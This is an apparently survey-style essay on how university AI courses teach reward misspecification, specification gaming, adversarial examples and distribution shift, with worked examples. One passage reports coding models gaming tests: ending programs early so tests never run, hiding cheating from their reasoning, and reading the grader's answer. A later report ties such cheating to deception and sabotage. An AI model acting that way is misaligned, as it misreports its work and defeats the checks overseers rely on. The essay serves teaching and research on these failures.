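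Stanford's spring 2025 Pac-Man homework included a graded problem on misalignment. Students ran two agents in a maze where ghosts had nearly trapped Pac-Man. The minimax agent, which assumes that ghosts play perfectly, always rushed at the nearest ghost and died. It calculated that it would lose whatever it did, and losing sooner gave a higher score because each move subtracted a point. The expectimax agent, which assumes that ghosts move at random, tried to escape and won about half the time. It scored about 532 for a win and −502 for a loss, an average of about 15. Students had to explain the difference, suggest a change to the scoring that would stop the minimax agent from dying immediately, and describe another faulty objective in two to five sentences.

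The homework called this an alignment problem, but both agents maximized the same score. The expectimax agent did better because its assumption about the ghosts was right. The minimax agent's main fault was a false belief about the world, and changing the score would only compensate for that belief. The proposed remedy also stays within the standard model, since the designer writes the better objective.

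A more technical Stanford homework from autumn 2025 has students train a simulated car to climb a hill, then write code that blocks any action that would take it to an unsafe speed. Graders mark only the one- or two-sentence explanation of the result. Students also design two versions of a self-driving car that learns on residential streets. For each, they specify the car's possible actions, its reward and how it explores, and explain how the design could cause or reduce harm. They therefore have to write an objective themselves and look for what it omits.

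Faulty objectives can also appear in Stanford's CS 221 as cases of bias. The worked example in the first homework is a hospital program that selects patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care reduced spending on their treatment. When staff used symptoms instead, the share of Black patients who would qualify rose from 17% to over 45%. The model solution correctly identifies racial bias, but the program also had the wrong objective, because it predicted cost when the hospital cared about illness.

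Percy Liang's 2025 lecture on AI and society led to a much broader Stanford homework assignment, in which students choose an AI product, use it for at least 20 minutes, test it for bias, and read its privacy and copyright policies. For one question, they write two or three sentences covering both the company's mission and whether the product might "reward hack". In spring 2026 the assignment, called an "AI Product Deep Dive", was an optional alternative to the final project.

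CS 221 has made students examine faulty objectives in graded written answers, but none of these assignments covers what a machine should do when its objective is uncertain. This material would fit easily because an off-switch game is a small decision tree with chance outcomes, and students already write expectimax code to solve such trees. Stanford's spring 2025 schedule lists no ethics lecture, so anyone studying only the syllabus would have missed the Pac-Man problem.

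### Bothell's paperclip game and bill of rights

Yusuf Pisan used ethics time differently when he redesigned his introductory AI course at Bothell in spring 2026. As he recounts in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, the 46 students first played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player acts as an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. They then wrote a two- to three-page paper on questions such as how a maximizer acquires new subgoals, whether human oversight can contain it, and whether its designers are responsible for the result. The assignment required far more writing about fixed objectives than the CS 221 homeworks do, but it involved no mathematics, and its five questions did not include Russell's alternative.

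The next three ethics exercises, in weeks 2 to 4, were about AI in the classroom. In the first, 44 students spent an hour in groups discussing how instructors should use AI. They endorsed a "Student Bill of AI Rights", which requires instructors to disclose their use of AI, let students appeal AI grades to a human, and solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. Pisan notes that Gemini, Google's AI model, had generated the exercise, which included those three rights as examples. Gemini had also added three citations, none of which held up when he checked them.

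These exercises gave students a say over a system that affected them, and Pisan agreed to follow the rules. The exercises taught little about why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal, which the course left to the paperclip paper. Pisan makes no claim about what students learned. In the course evaluations, some students objected to how much he relied on AI himself, and one wrote that it "felt like I was being taught by Claude".

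## Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning courses

Students in a reinforcement learning course can see the effects of a faulty objective in their own work. They train an agent on a reward, watch a video of what it learned, and sometimes find that it scores well without doing the task. The course already teaches the algorithms that search for high reward, so an instructor needs little extra theory to explain why this happens and when it would be dangerous.

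Many students never choose a reward because homework environments usually come with one. In Harvard's *Designing Reward Functions*, a set of slides for an introductory course, the instructor points out that the rewards studied so far were all clearly defined, then has students write their own. LMU's *Practical RL*, a page of course notes, lists the reward function first among design decisions, above the discount factor and learning rate, but only for environments that don't supply a reward.

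### A boat that never finishes

The total that an agent tries to maximize is called its discounted return, and the number γ that shrinks later rewards is the discount factor:

G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a boat in a racing game can finish after 10 steps and earn 20, or circle forever past a target that pays 1 every two steps. Finishing is worth 20γ¹⁰, and circling is worth

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ² / (1 − γ²)

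| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Prize needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.99 | 18.1 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 499.3 | 504.3 |

The boat finishes the race when the discount factor is 0.95, but never finishes when it is above about 0.967. An agent that plans further ahead therefore does worse at racing, even though the learning algorithm has no bug in either case.

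A student might fix this by lowering the discount factor, but that makes the agent short-sighted about everything else. Raising the prize also works, but only until someone changes the discount factor again. A better fix is to stop rewarding targets and subtract 1 point per step until the boat finishes. Without discounting, the return is then minus the time taken, and the aim of a race is to minimize that time. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a 2024 lecture for a course at UT Austin, Knox recommends rewards of this kind because people can interpret the total. Knox's general rule is to specify how to measure outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them.

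### From CoastRunners to coding agents

Deng and Rivera taught a real case of reward misspecification in Stanford's introductory AI course. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the racecourse but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. Deng and Rivera explained that the agent didn't win the race because it did exactly what it was told.

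Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and it is older than deep learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, describes a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design a circuit that generated an oscillating signal, but produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of about 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

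By 2025 researchers were finding the same behavior in language models that write code. Developers often train these models by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI caught a model ending programs early so that the tests never ran. When they penalized it for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 searched the grading program for the answer the program had already computed.

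The boat exploited points that the game offered, whereas these models interfered with the measurement. Researchers at Anthropic found in late 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated tests. Telling the model during training that cheating on those tasks was acceptable largely prevented this. An instructor who teaches only *CoastRunners* may leave students thinking that reward hacking is a funny problem limited to old video games.

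### What reward shaping can repair

Designers often add small rewards because the real reward comes too late to learn from. In chess, an agent might play thousands of games before it wins one. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, compare the extra rewards to breadcrumbs. In their example, the agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen.

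These hints can change the best strategy. Suppose the agent can win at once for 1 point, or first capture six more pawns, which raises its chance of losing from 0 to 20%. Delaying has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent risks a won game to collect pawns. In a similar case in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward its goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the bicycle circled near the start. The cover of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, shows a design based on the paths of Randløv's bicycle.

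In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

γ(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ²(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −γΦ(s₀)

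If the potentials are bounded and equal zero wherever a run ends, they all cancel except the first, because each later one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first potential depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

If the near side of the boat's loop has potential 0 and the far side has potential 1, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the boat gains 0.99 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99 and exactly cancels the gain. The boat can no longer earn extra reward from the hint by going in circles.

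Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may do no harm in the environment a student is using, but this is not guaranteed.

Potential-based shaping can fix errors that come from hints but not errors in the original reward, because the theorem guarantees that it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the game still gives a reward of 1 for every target, circling remains the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99, whatever potential the designer adds. Nor can this kind of shaping add a concern that the original reward omits. A penalty for ramming other boats, for example, is meant to change the best policy, so it can't be potential-based.

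Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and found that 13 added shaping rewards, which are hints meant to guide learning. They could examine eight of those rewards in full. None of the eight papers separated the hints from the real objective or used a recognized method for shaping rewards safely, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward.

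### Reward design as debugging and as a safety problem

An instructor can teach reward design as debugging. When the agent learns the wrong thing, the student changes the reward and trains again until the video looks right. Experts also work this way. Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. But they also found that a reward that gives the best results with one learning algorithm can do worse with another. The designer has overfitted the reward to the algorithm, much as a classifier can overfit its training data. Switching to a better algorithm, which is normally safe, can then cause the agent to learn the wrong thing again.

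Treating the reward as a safety problem means checking which behavior it scores higher before anyone trains an agent. Knox has students compare two trips by hand. In one, a car gets 1 point for each of four stretches of road, then crashes and loses 1. In the other, the car stays parked. The reward fails the test because the crash scores 3 and parking scores 0. Seven of nine published driving rewards also failed. One of them, by Min and colleagues (2019), gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than offset a crash.

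A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still lead an agent to take too much risk. Suppose reaching the destination is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. If a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, the expected reward for driving is 10p − 50(1 − p), which is higher than the reward for parking whenever p is above 5/6. An agent maximizing this reward would therefore drive even if nearly one trip in six ended in a crash. The calculation reveals a problem that watching a few successful trips would not.

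Small errors in rewards can also have large effects. In *Reward Learning*, notes for a Stanford course on Markov decision processes, Van Roy (2025) analyzes what happens when designers reward a step toward a goal as if it were a goal. Suppose an agent waits an average of 100 steps for an opportunity, receives −1 for one step of preparation, and then receives 20 on the next step before the wait begins again. Its average reward is 19 per 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly sets the reward for preparation to 1, taking every opportunity averages about 0.21 per step under the faulty reward, while preparing forever averages 1. The agent therefore prepares forever and receives a true reward of −1 on every step, the worst possible result.

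Some tasks have no correct reward. Abel and Herrmann give the example of an agent on a grid told to "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. If always going left and always going right are both best, then left and right are equally good in every square, so a policy that mixes them is also best. No reward that depends only on the current square and move can rule out the mixture. A student who treats this as a bug could keep adjusting the reward values indefinitely without fixing it.

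artint.info's *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a delivery robot that, like the taxi told to hurry to the airport, may cause harm that its reward leaves out, such as spilling coffee on the carpet. An instructor could turn such a case into a graded exercise by scoring each agent twice, once with the reward it trained on and once with a measure that it never saw. Students would then have to explain the gap between the two scores.

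### Harvard's ride-share module

Harvard's CS 184 added a class on reward functions and ethics in fall 2022. In *CS 184*, Donohue explains that the topic was chosen because reinforcement learning, unlike other kinds of machine learning, produces actions, and the reward function determines whether an action counts as a success. The class aimed to have students recognize that a correct reward matters and that choosing one involves values, and explain in words why different rewards benefit different groups.

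Students first read two short excerpts from the philosopher John Rawls. They also read news stories about a ruling that Uber need not provide wheelchair-accessible cars in every city and about ride-share prices that were higher in non-white areas. In class, groups discussed a ride-share company that uses reinforcement learning to set prices. Donohue invented this case because real companies were not yet using reinforcement learning this way. The groups then reconsidered the case using Rawls's idea of giving priority to the people who are worst off.

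One version of that idea, maximin, picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Suppose one pricing policy gives three groups benefits of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 4. The first has the higher total, 21 against 16, but maximin picks the second because its lowest benefit is 4 rather than 1. An agent trained to maximize the total would learn different prices from one trained to maximize the minimum, and debugging would not show which is right.

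For the assessment, students answered a problem-set question in a paragraph of five to seven sentences. They chose one concept, argued whether it belonged in a just utility function, and explained whether the worst-off would do better under a different function. They could ignore complications such as competitors' prices and shareholders' demands. Donohue reports high participation and advises future instructors to specify the states and actions, because otherwise the discussion becomes too abstract. Donohue does not report any measure of what students learned.

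Later Harvard slides have students compare four rewards for a ride-share company: the company's income, drivers' hourly pay, rides per hour, and total distance traveled (to be minimized). For each, students discuss whose interests it favors and how it might affect society. An agent could minimize distance by never sending a car, and an instructor could point out this loophole to cover specification gaming with the same example.

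The slides then combine income, drivers' pay and ride numbers with equal weights, which doesn't guarantee that each has equal influence. If a decision typically changes income by thousands of dollars and ride numbers by a few dozen, income will determine the result in almost every case. Students end by considering whether their own algorithm could go wrong and how to prevent it.

The ethics class was still in the course two years later, in fall 2024. Harvard's *CS/Stat 184(0): Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* lists it as one of 23 classes, two weeks after the midterm, with one or two graded questions. Donohue's question made students defend a choice of values, but they could answer it without considering how an agent might exploit the reward they had chosen.

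### Stanford's value alignment module

Stanford's CS 234 starts instead with what an AI system should be aligned to. According to Stanford's *Reinforcement Learning*, a short description of the module, students consider four possible targets for a chatbot: what users intend, what they prefer, what is in their best interests, and what is morally right.

A designer who writes "reward helpful answers" has not specified whether a chatbot should act on a user's intentions, their informed preferences, their interests, or morality, and these targets can conflict. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to praise a business plan before they borrow money for it. Praising the plan follows their intention. But they might prefer criticism if they knew the plan had a serious flaw, and it might be best for them not to borrow at all. The moral choice also depends on how it would affect the relatives whose savings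 they want to use.

Hu (*Value Alignment*, 2026) taught the module in winter 2026 with slides based on earlier material by Dan Webber. The first part dealt with the user and included flattery by chatbots as a case. The second part dealt with everyone else, and students discussed personal AI agents that buy concert tickets at the best price when many other people's agents have the same goal. Each agent might do exactly what its owner wants, but together they push up prices and leave some buyers at a disadvantage.

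Hu then compared two ways to align a system with morality. A top-down designer writes moral principles into the reward. This can lead to what Hu calls moral "reward hacking", and students had to think of a surprising way for an agent to maximize total happiness. A bottom-up designer has the system learn from examples of human behavior instead, but must choose whose behavior to use. The examples may also miss rare events. A car that learns from ordinary human driving, for instance, might never get an example of what to do when its brakes fail. Hu told students that neither approach guarantees moral behavior, though some alignments are better than others.

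Reward engineering was worth 13 of the 94 points on the third assignment in Stanford's *CS 234* (2025). Students explained the risks of a wrong reward and gave an example of a reward that looks adequate but could have unintended consequences. They then trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and watched a video to see whether it did the task as they expected. The Hopper reward was a standard one, so it might not produce any surprising behavior.

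Another 4 points were for a question about a news app that records which topics users say they want and which articles they linger on. Students identified which of these are stated preferences and which are revealed by behavior, suggested a reward that a company might pick, and discussed the ethics of favoring one kind over the other. They also proposed a way to test whether users' preferences change over time. The question is similar to Hu's first part, but it concerns only the app's users, so it does not test the material on harm to others.

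In Stanford's 2026 schedule, students hand in the third assignment 17 days before the session on alignment. An instructor could move that session to week 5, next to the class on human feedback, and have students use its material when they write about Hopper.

Stanford's CS 234 has covered value alignment since at least 2021. Its slides that year included an example of a health app that earned a reward of 1 for a blood pressure reading in the healthy range and lost 0.05 for using medication. An app that maximized this reward one reading at a time would recommend medication whenever it raised the chance of a healthy reading by more than five percentage points, regardless of side effects.

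### The standard textbook and other courses

Sutton and Barto treat reward design as both a debugging problem and a safety problem. Early in the book, they warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them but lose the game. In one section of the last chapter, they describe how designers adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent learns what they want. In another, they warn that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward. The safety discussion comes at the end of a long book, so a course that follows the chapters in order may never reach it.

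David Silver's 2015 lectures at University College London have also influenced many courses. *CSC415* (2026), a University of Toronto Mississauga course, still lists them as an inspiration. The ten lecture titles in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* cover planning, prediction, control, exploration and games, and none mentions reward design or safety. The first lecture does present the reward hypothesis, which *Lecture notes on Reinforcement Learning* summarizes as the claim that every goal can be described as maximizing expected cumulative reward. An instructor could follow it with Abel and Herrmann's counterexample.

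Recent courses spend more time on where rewards come from, and usually treat this as a technical subject. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a lecture on reward learning in week 4, followed by one on training language models with preferences (the subject of a later section). Both come before the midterm, which is worth 25% of the grade and could cover them. None of the course's session titles mentions safety or ethics. The University of Washington's spring 2026 course has a session on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior.

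Some instructors have gone further. At Carnegie Mellon, Dabhi and Goel designed a session for a deep reinforcement learning course in robotics (*Ethics Module*, 2021). It includes reading before class, online posts about ethical considerations and a discussion assignment. The University of Colorado Boulder's *CSCA 5922* is a whole course on reward design and safety. It introduces reward engineering as the problem of translating a designer's intent into a signal that an agent can optimize. Students have to choose the course, but once enrolled they cannot skip the subject as they could a single ethics lecture, because five quizzes make up 70% of the grade and a final exam the other 30%.

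## Adversarial examples and distribution shift in deep learning courses

Deep learning instructors have taught adversarial examples and distribution shift for about a decade, usually without calling them safety topics. Both can be taught with a short formula, an experiment that needs little compute, and exercises with answers that a grader can check. That is probably why courses that left out most other safety content included them.

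### How small changes fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that changes a person could hardly see made AlexNet, an image classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. In tests on handwritten digits, the target network misclassified every altered image. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

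Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, which they based on an argument about linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Every change then pushes the score up by 0.001, and together they move it by

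0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1

If a positive score means "collapsed lung", the attack mislabels an X-ray that originally scored −0.5, although it changes no single input much. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. The attack gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of the same size the score would move by about 150.

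Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they behave almost linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss J changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In one test, a simple model that classified digits as 3s or 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. An adversarial attack raised the error rate to 99% by changing each pixel's value by a quarter of its range. The change was visible, but the digits were still readable.

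Researchers dispute whether linearity causes adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the network's behavior between an image and its adversarial version and found many linear pieces, where the linearity argument assumes one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) instead attributes adversarial examples to class boundaries that are tilted and lie very close to the data. The attack works whichever explanation is right, so an instructor can teach the formula without settling the question.

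### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defense is to train the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), wrote this as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The attacker picks the change δ that raises the model's loss the most without altering any pixel by more than ε, and the designer picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss under these attacks. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the current model, then adjusts the model to classify the attacked images correctly. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each update requires about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

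Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training as a regularizer, a technique that helps a model do well on new data. In their tests on digits, it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and one network's ordinary error rate also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Later researchers found that adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Mądry and Kolter explained in *Adversarial Robustness* that this happens because standard training uses every feature that correlates with the label, even weakly, while a robust model has to do without the weak ones, which an attacker can easily reverse.

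Suppose a classifier has one strong clue, worth +1 or −1, that matches the true label 90% of the time. It also has 100 weak clues, each averaging 0.2 in the direction of the true label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Adding up the weak clues gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.4 can turn each weak average from 0.2 to −0.2, but cannot change the sign of the strong clue.

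| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the 100 weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Uses only the strong clue | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training prefers the first classifier and adversarial training the second, which costs 7.7 percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The "Environment and Distribution Shift" section of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* defines three kinds of shift by what changes between training and use. Here x is the input, such as an X-ray, and y is its label.

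| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | The hospital buys a different scanner |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x given y) | An emergency department sees more collapsed lungs |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), what the label means | Possibly P(x) | Radiologists start to count smaller collapses |

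A single accuracy figure can hide how much a distribution shift will matter. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on patients in group A and 60% accurate on patients in group B. If 90% of the test patients are in group A, the model's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At a hospital where the groups are equal in size, its overall accuracy is 77.5%.

Importance weighting can predict that drop from the original test set. It multiplies each case by the ratio of its probability in the new setting, p(x), to its probability in the old one, q(x):

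β(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Each patient in group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each in group B gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 test patients, the model is correct for 855 in group A and 60 in group B. The weighted total is 855 × (0.5 / 0.9) + 60 × 5 = 775 out of 1,000. A developer can also put the weights into the training loss, so that errors on group B count more.

Real inputs rarely come in two labeled groups, so developers usually have to estimate the ratio. The textbook's method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This requires X-rays from the new hospital but no labels for them.

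The method fails if the training data contain no patients from group B, because the weight would be 0.5 / 0. With one group B patient in 1,000, the weight is 500, and half of the estimate depends on that person. Weighting also can't fix concept shift, because the old labels are now wrong.

Label shift has its own correction, which reweights the training examples by class. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of collapsed lungs and 10% of healthy ones, and at a new hospital it flags 26% of all X-rays. If p is the share of patients there with a collapsed lung, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. If the share in training was 5%, each training X-ray of a collapsed lung gets a weight of 20/5 = 4. But if a new scanner caused the extra flags, the calculation still gives 20%, and the error can't be detected from these numbers.

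### How the topics entered courses

Instructors were teaching adversarial examples within about a year of the fast gradient sign attack. Slides from a 2015 University of Toronto lecture noted that students already used gradients to change a network's weights and could also use them to change an image's pixels. The demonstration seems to have altered a photo of Sanja Fidler, a computer vision professor there, so that a network labeled it a fiddler crab.

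By 2016, students in CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course, were writing an adversarial attack for an assignment. In a copy of the assignment on notebook.community, they complete a function that changes an image until the network gives it a chosen label. A Georgia Tech course later used a Stanford assignment that included these "fooling images".

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, also lectured on the subject. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), a guest lecture at Berkeley on October 5, covered attacks on commercial classifiers and malware detectors, as well as hypothetical attacks on self-driving cars. He gave a talk with the same title to a security seminar at Stanford in January 2017. Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) for CS231n lists a guest lecture with that title on May 30.

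Goodfellow's recorded lecture on adversarial examples became a standard reference. Solberg (2019), in *Network visualizaton and adverserial fooling*, told students at the University of Oslo that there was no good text on the subject and sent them to the lecture. Arulraj (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, based a Georgia Tech lecture on Goodfellow's slides, and the University of British Columbia reused Stanford's slides.

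Mądry and Kolter gave their tutorial in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and published notes and code with it. They listed three reasons to worry about brittle models: security, safety and "ML Alignment". According to the abstract on NeurIPS's *Adversarial Robustness* page, the tutorial would go beyond treating robustness "solely as a security question" and discuss its role as a regularizer.

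Distribution shift entered deep learning courses mainly through a textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*. An early version of its section on the topic, titled *Environment*, explained covariate shift and attributed many failed deployments to developers ignoring where their data came from. Alexander Smola and Mu Li, who co-wrote the book, taught a Berkeley course from it in spring 2019. The section is now part of the chapter on linear classification, so students can learn it early. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania cover the same three kinds of shift as the book and derive the weights for label shift.

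Few courses taught adversarial examples and distribution shift together. Levine did so in *Adversarial Examples*, a full lecture in Berkeley's spring 2021 deep learning course. The lecture began with distribution shift. In one example, a model learned to rely on differences between scanners, a shortcut like the one in the hip fracture data. This can happen when one hospital has both a different machine and sicker patients. Levine then presented adversarial examples as another sign that models learn the patterns in a dataset rather than what the objects look like.

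### What courses kept in 2025 and 2026

CS231n has kept adversarial examples but given them less room.

| Year | Where CS231n covered adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| 2017 | One of three topics in a lecture on visualizing networks, plus the guest lecture |
| 2019 | One of three topics in the visualization lecture |
| 2022 | One of three topics in the visualization lecture |
| 2025 | One of six topics in a lecture that also covered object detection and segmentation |

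The guest lecturers in the Stanford (2019) schedule were Timnit Gebru, on fairness and ethics in computer vision, and Nick Haber, on neuroscience. In the later schedules, adversarial examples come before the midterm instead of after it. Stanford taught them 19 days before the 2022 exam, and Stanford's *Schedule* for 2025 lists them two weeks before the exam, so both midterms could have tested them. None of the four schedules lists distribution shift.

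The University of Washington taught adversarial examples in one 2026 offering of its deep learning course and apparently dropped them from the next. In their January lecture *Interpretability*, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) spent about 5 of 86 slides on the topic. The lecture was covered in a midterm a week later. The slides explained how to fool a network and pointed students to Goodfellow's 2017 lecture, and one was about person detectors and self-driving cars. They did not cover adversarial training.

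*Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), the closing lecture of the June offering, had no section on adversarial examples. It instead covered newer methods for studying what happens inside a network, such as sparse autoencoders, which separate the network's internal signals into concepts that people can recognize. But Krishna and Kamath opened by asking how anyone could trust these models to diagnose diseases and drive cars. They also discussed a bird classifier that relied on the background and an image classifier that used watermarks to recognize cartons, so students learned about shortcuts that can fail under distribution shift.

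Other courses treat these topics as supplementary. Shafi's *Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered them on April 6 as the second "advanced topic" in a general machine learning course. The overview of the University of Illinois' *Spring 2026 CS444/ECE494 Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2026) mentions neither topic, though individual lectures may cover them. Stanford's fullest treatment of distribution shift was in CS 329S, a separate course on deploying models, where Huyen taught it alongside the causes of system failures and the feedback loops that a model's predictions can create.

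### Why instructors adopted them

Adversarial examples suit a deep learning course because the attack uses the same gradients as training. The experiment also needs little setup. Georgia Tech's students needed only a trained network and a small set of images, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes software that runs the fast attack with one function call. Grading is easy because the network either outputs the chosen wrong label or does not. The topic can also serve a purely mathematical aim. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data* at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used adversarial training as an example of a general minimax problem.

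The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In his Berkeley lecture, Goodfellow dates attacks on spam filters to 2004, and deep learning instructors took up the subject only after the low-compute attack appeared. But CS231n began in 2015, so the dates would look much the same if the topic had simply entered teaching when the courses began.

A rival explanation, research fashion, accounts well for the 2017 guest lecture and for Washington's switch to sparse autoencoders. But it does not explain why CS231n spent less time on adversarial examples after 2017, while researchers published more and more papers about them, or which parts of the topic stayed in courses. Much of the research was about defenses, but the January slides at Washington kept only the attack, which fits well with the code for visualizing a network.

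Textbook authors also promoted their own research. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning* (2016), written with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has a section on adversarial training. Smola and Zachary Lipton, who co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*, had published the label-shift correction with Yu-Xiang Wang in 2018. Their research may best explain how distribution shift got into the book, but authors' interests can't explain why instructors in Oslo, Atlanta and Vancouver borrowed other people's material. Those interests probably led to the first lessons, which then spread partly because they were easy to reuse.

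Distribution shift can be taught with a formula, a small experiment and a gradable answer, yet no CS231n schedule in the table lists it, so those three features may not be enough to get a topic into a course. The reason may be that any trained network has adversarial examples, whereas students meet distribution shift only if someone builds it into the data. Standard datasets usually draw the training and test images from the same source. A topic probably also has to work with the models and data that students already have.

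None of these instructors recorded why they chose the topics, and a search for lessons on adversarial examples mostly finds courses that teach them. The explanation fits the known cases, but nobody has tested it on a representative sample of courses.

### Teaching without an attacker or a deployment

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as a counterintuitive property of networks, and many instructors kept that framing. Goodfellow's textbook puts adversarial training in the chapter on regularization. Cevher's lecture presents better interpretability as a further benefit of adversarial training, using images of diseased retinas. A 2021 lecture at Bar-Ilan University moved from word translation to adversarial examples with the words "and now for something completely different".

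Students who learn about adversarial examples through a limit on how much each pixel can change may never consider who would attack a system, what that person could change and what they would gain. The limit simplifies the mathematics, but a model that resists every small change may still fail when a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal. Levine warned students that "real attackers don't care about your definitions". Mądry and Kolter called the choice of allowed changes "an important question" and then put it aside.

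Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile also depends on how often attackers alter inputs and how much harm the resulting mistakes do. In the example with strong and weak clues, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 8% of inputs. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust classifier is the better choice once attackers alter 0.9% of inputs. A student who knows only that adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.7 points would reject it in both cases.

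Some instructors introduced adversarial examples by starting with a security threat. Shafi opened with a stop sign that a classifier read as a speed limit sign after researchers put stickers on it. A 2019 machine learning course at the University of Washington used road signs to explain why the attacks raised serious security concerns, and a 2018 security course at MIT covered many of the same examples. These courses show that the threat takes little time to explain, so lack of time is a poor reason to omit it.

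A course that reduces distribution shift to weights leaves out the cases that reweighting cannot fix. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy older men, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without learning anything about the disease. Importance weighting could not fix this because the data contained hardly any healthy older men to weight, so the company needed different blood samples.

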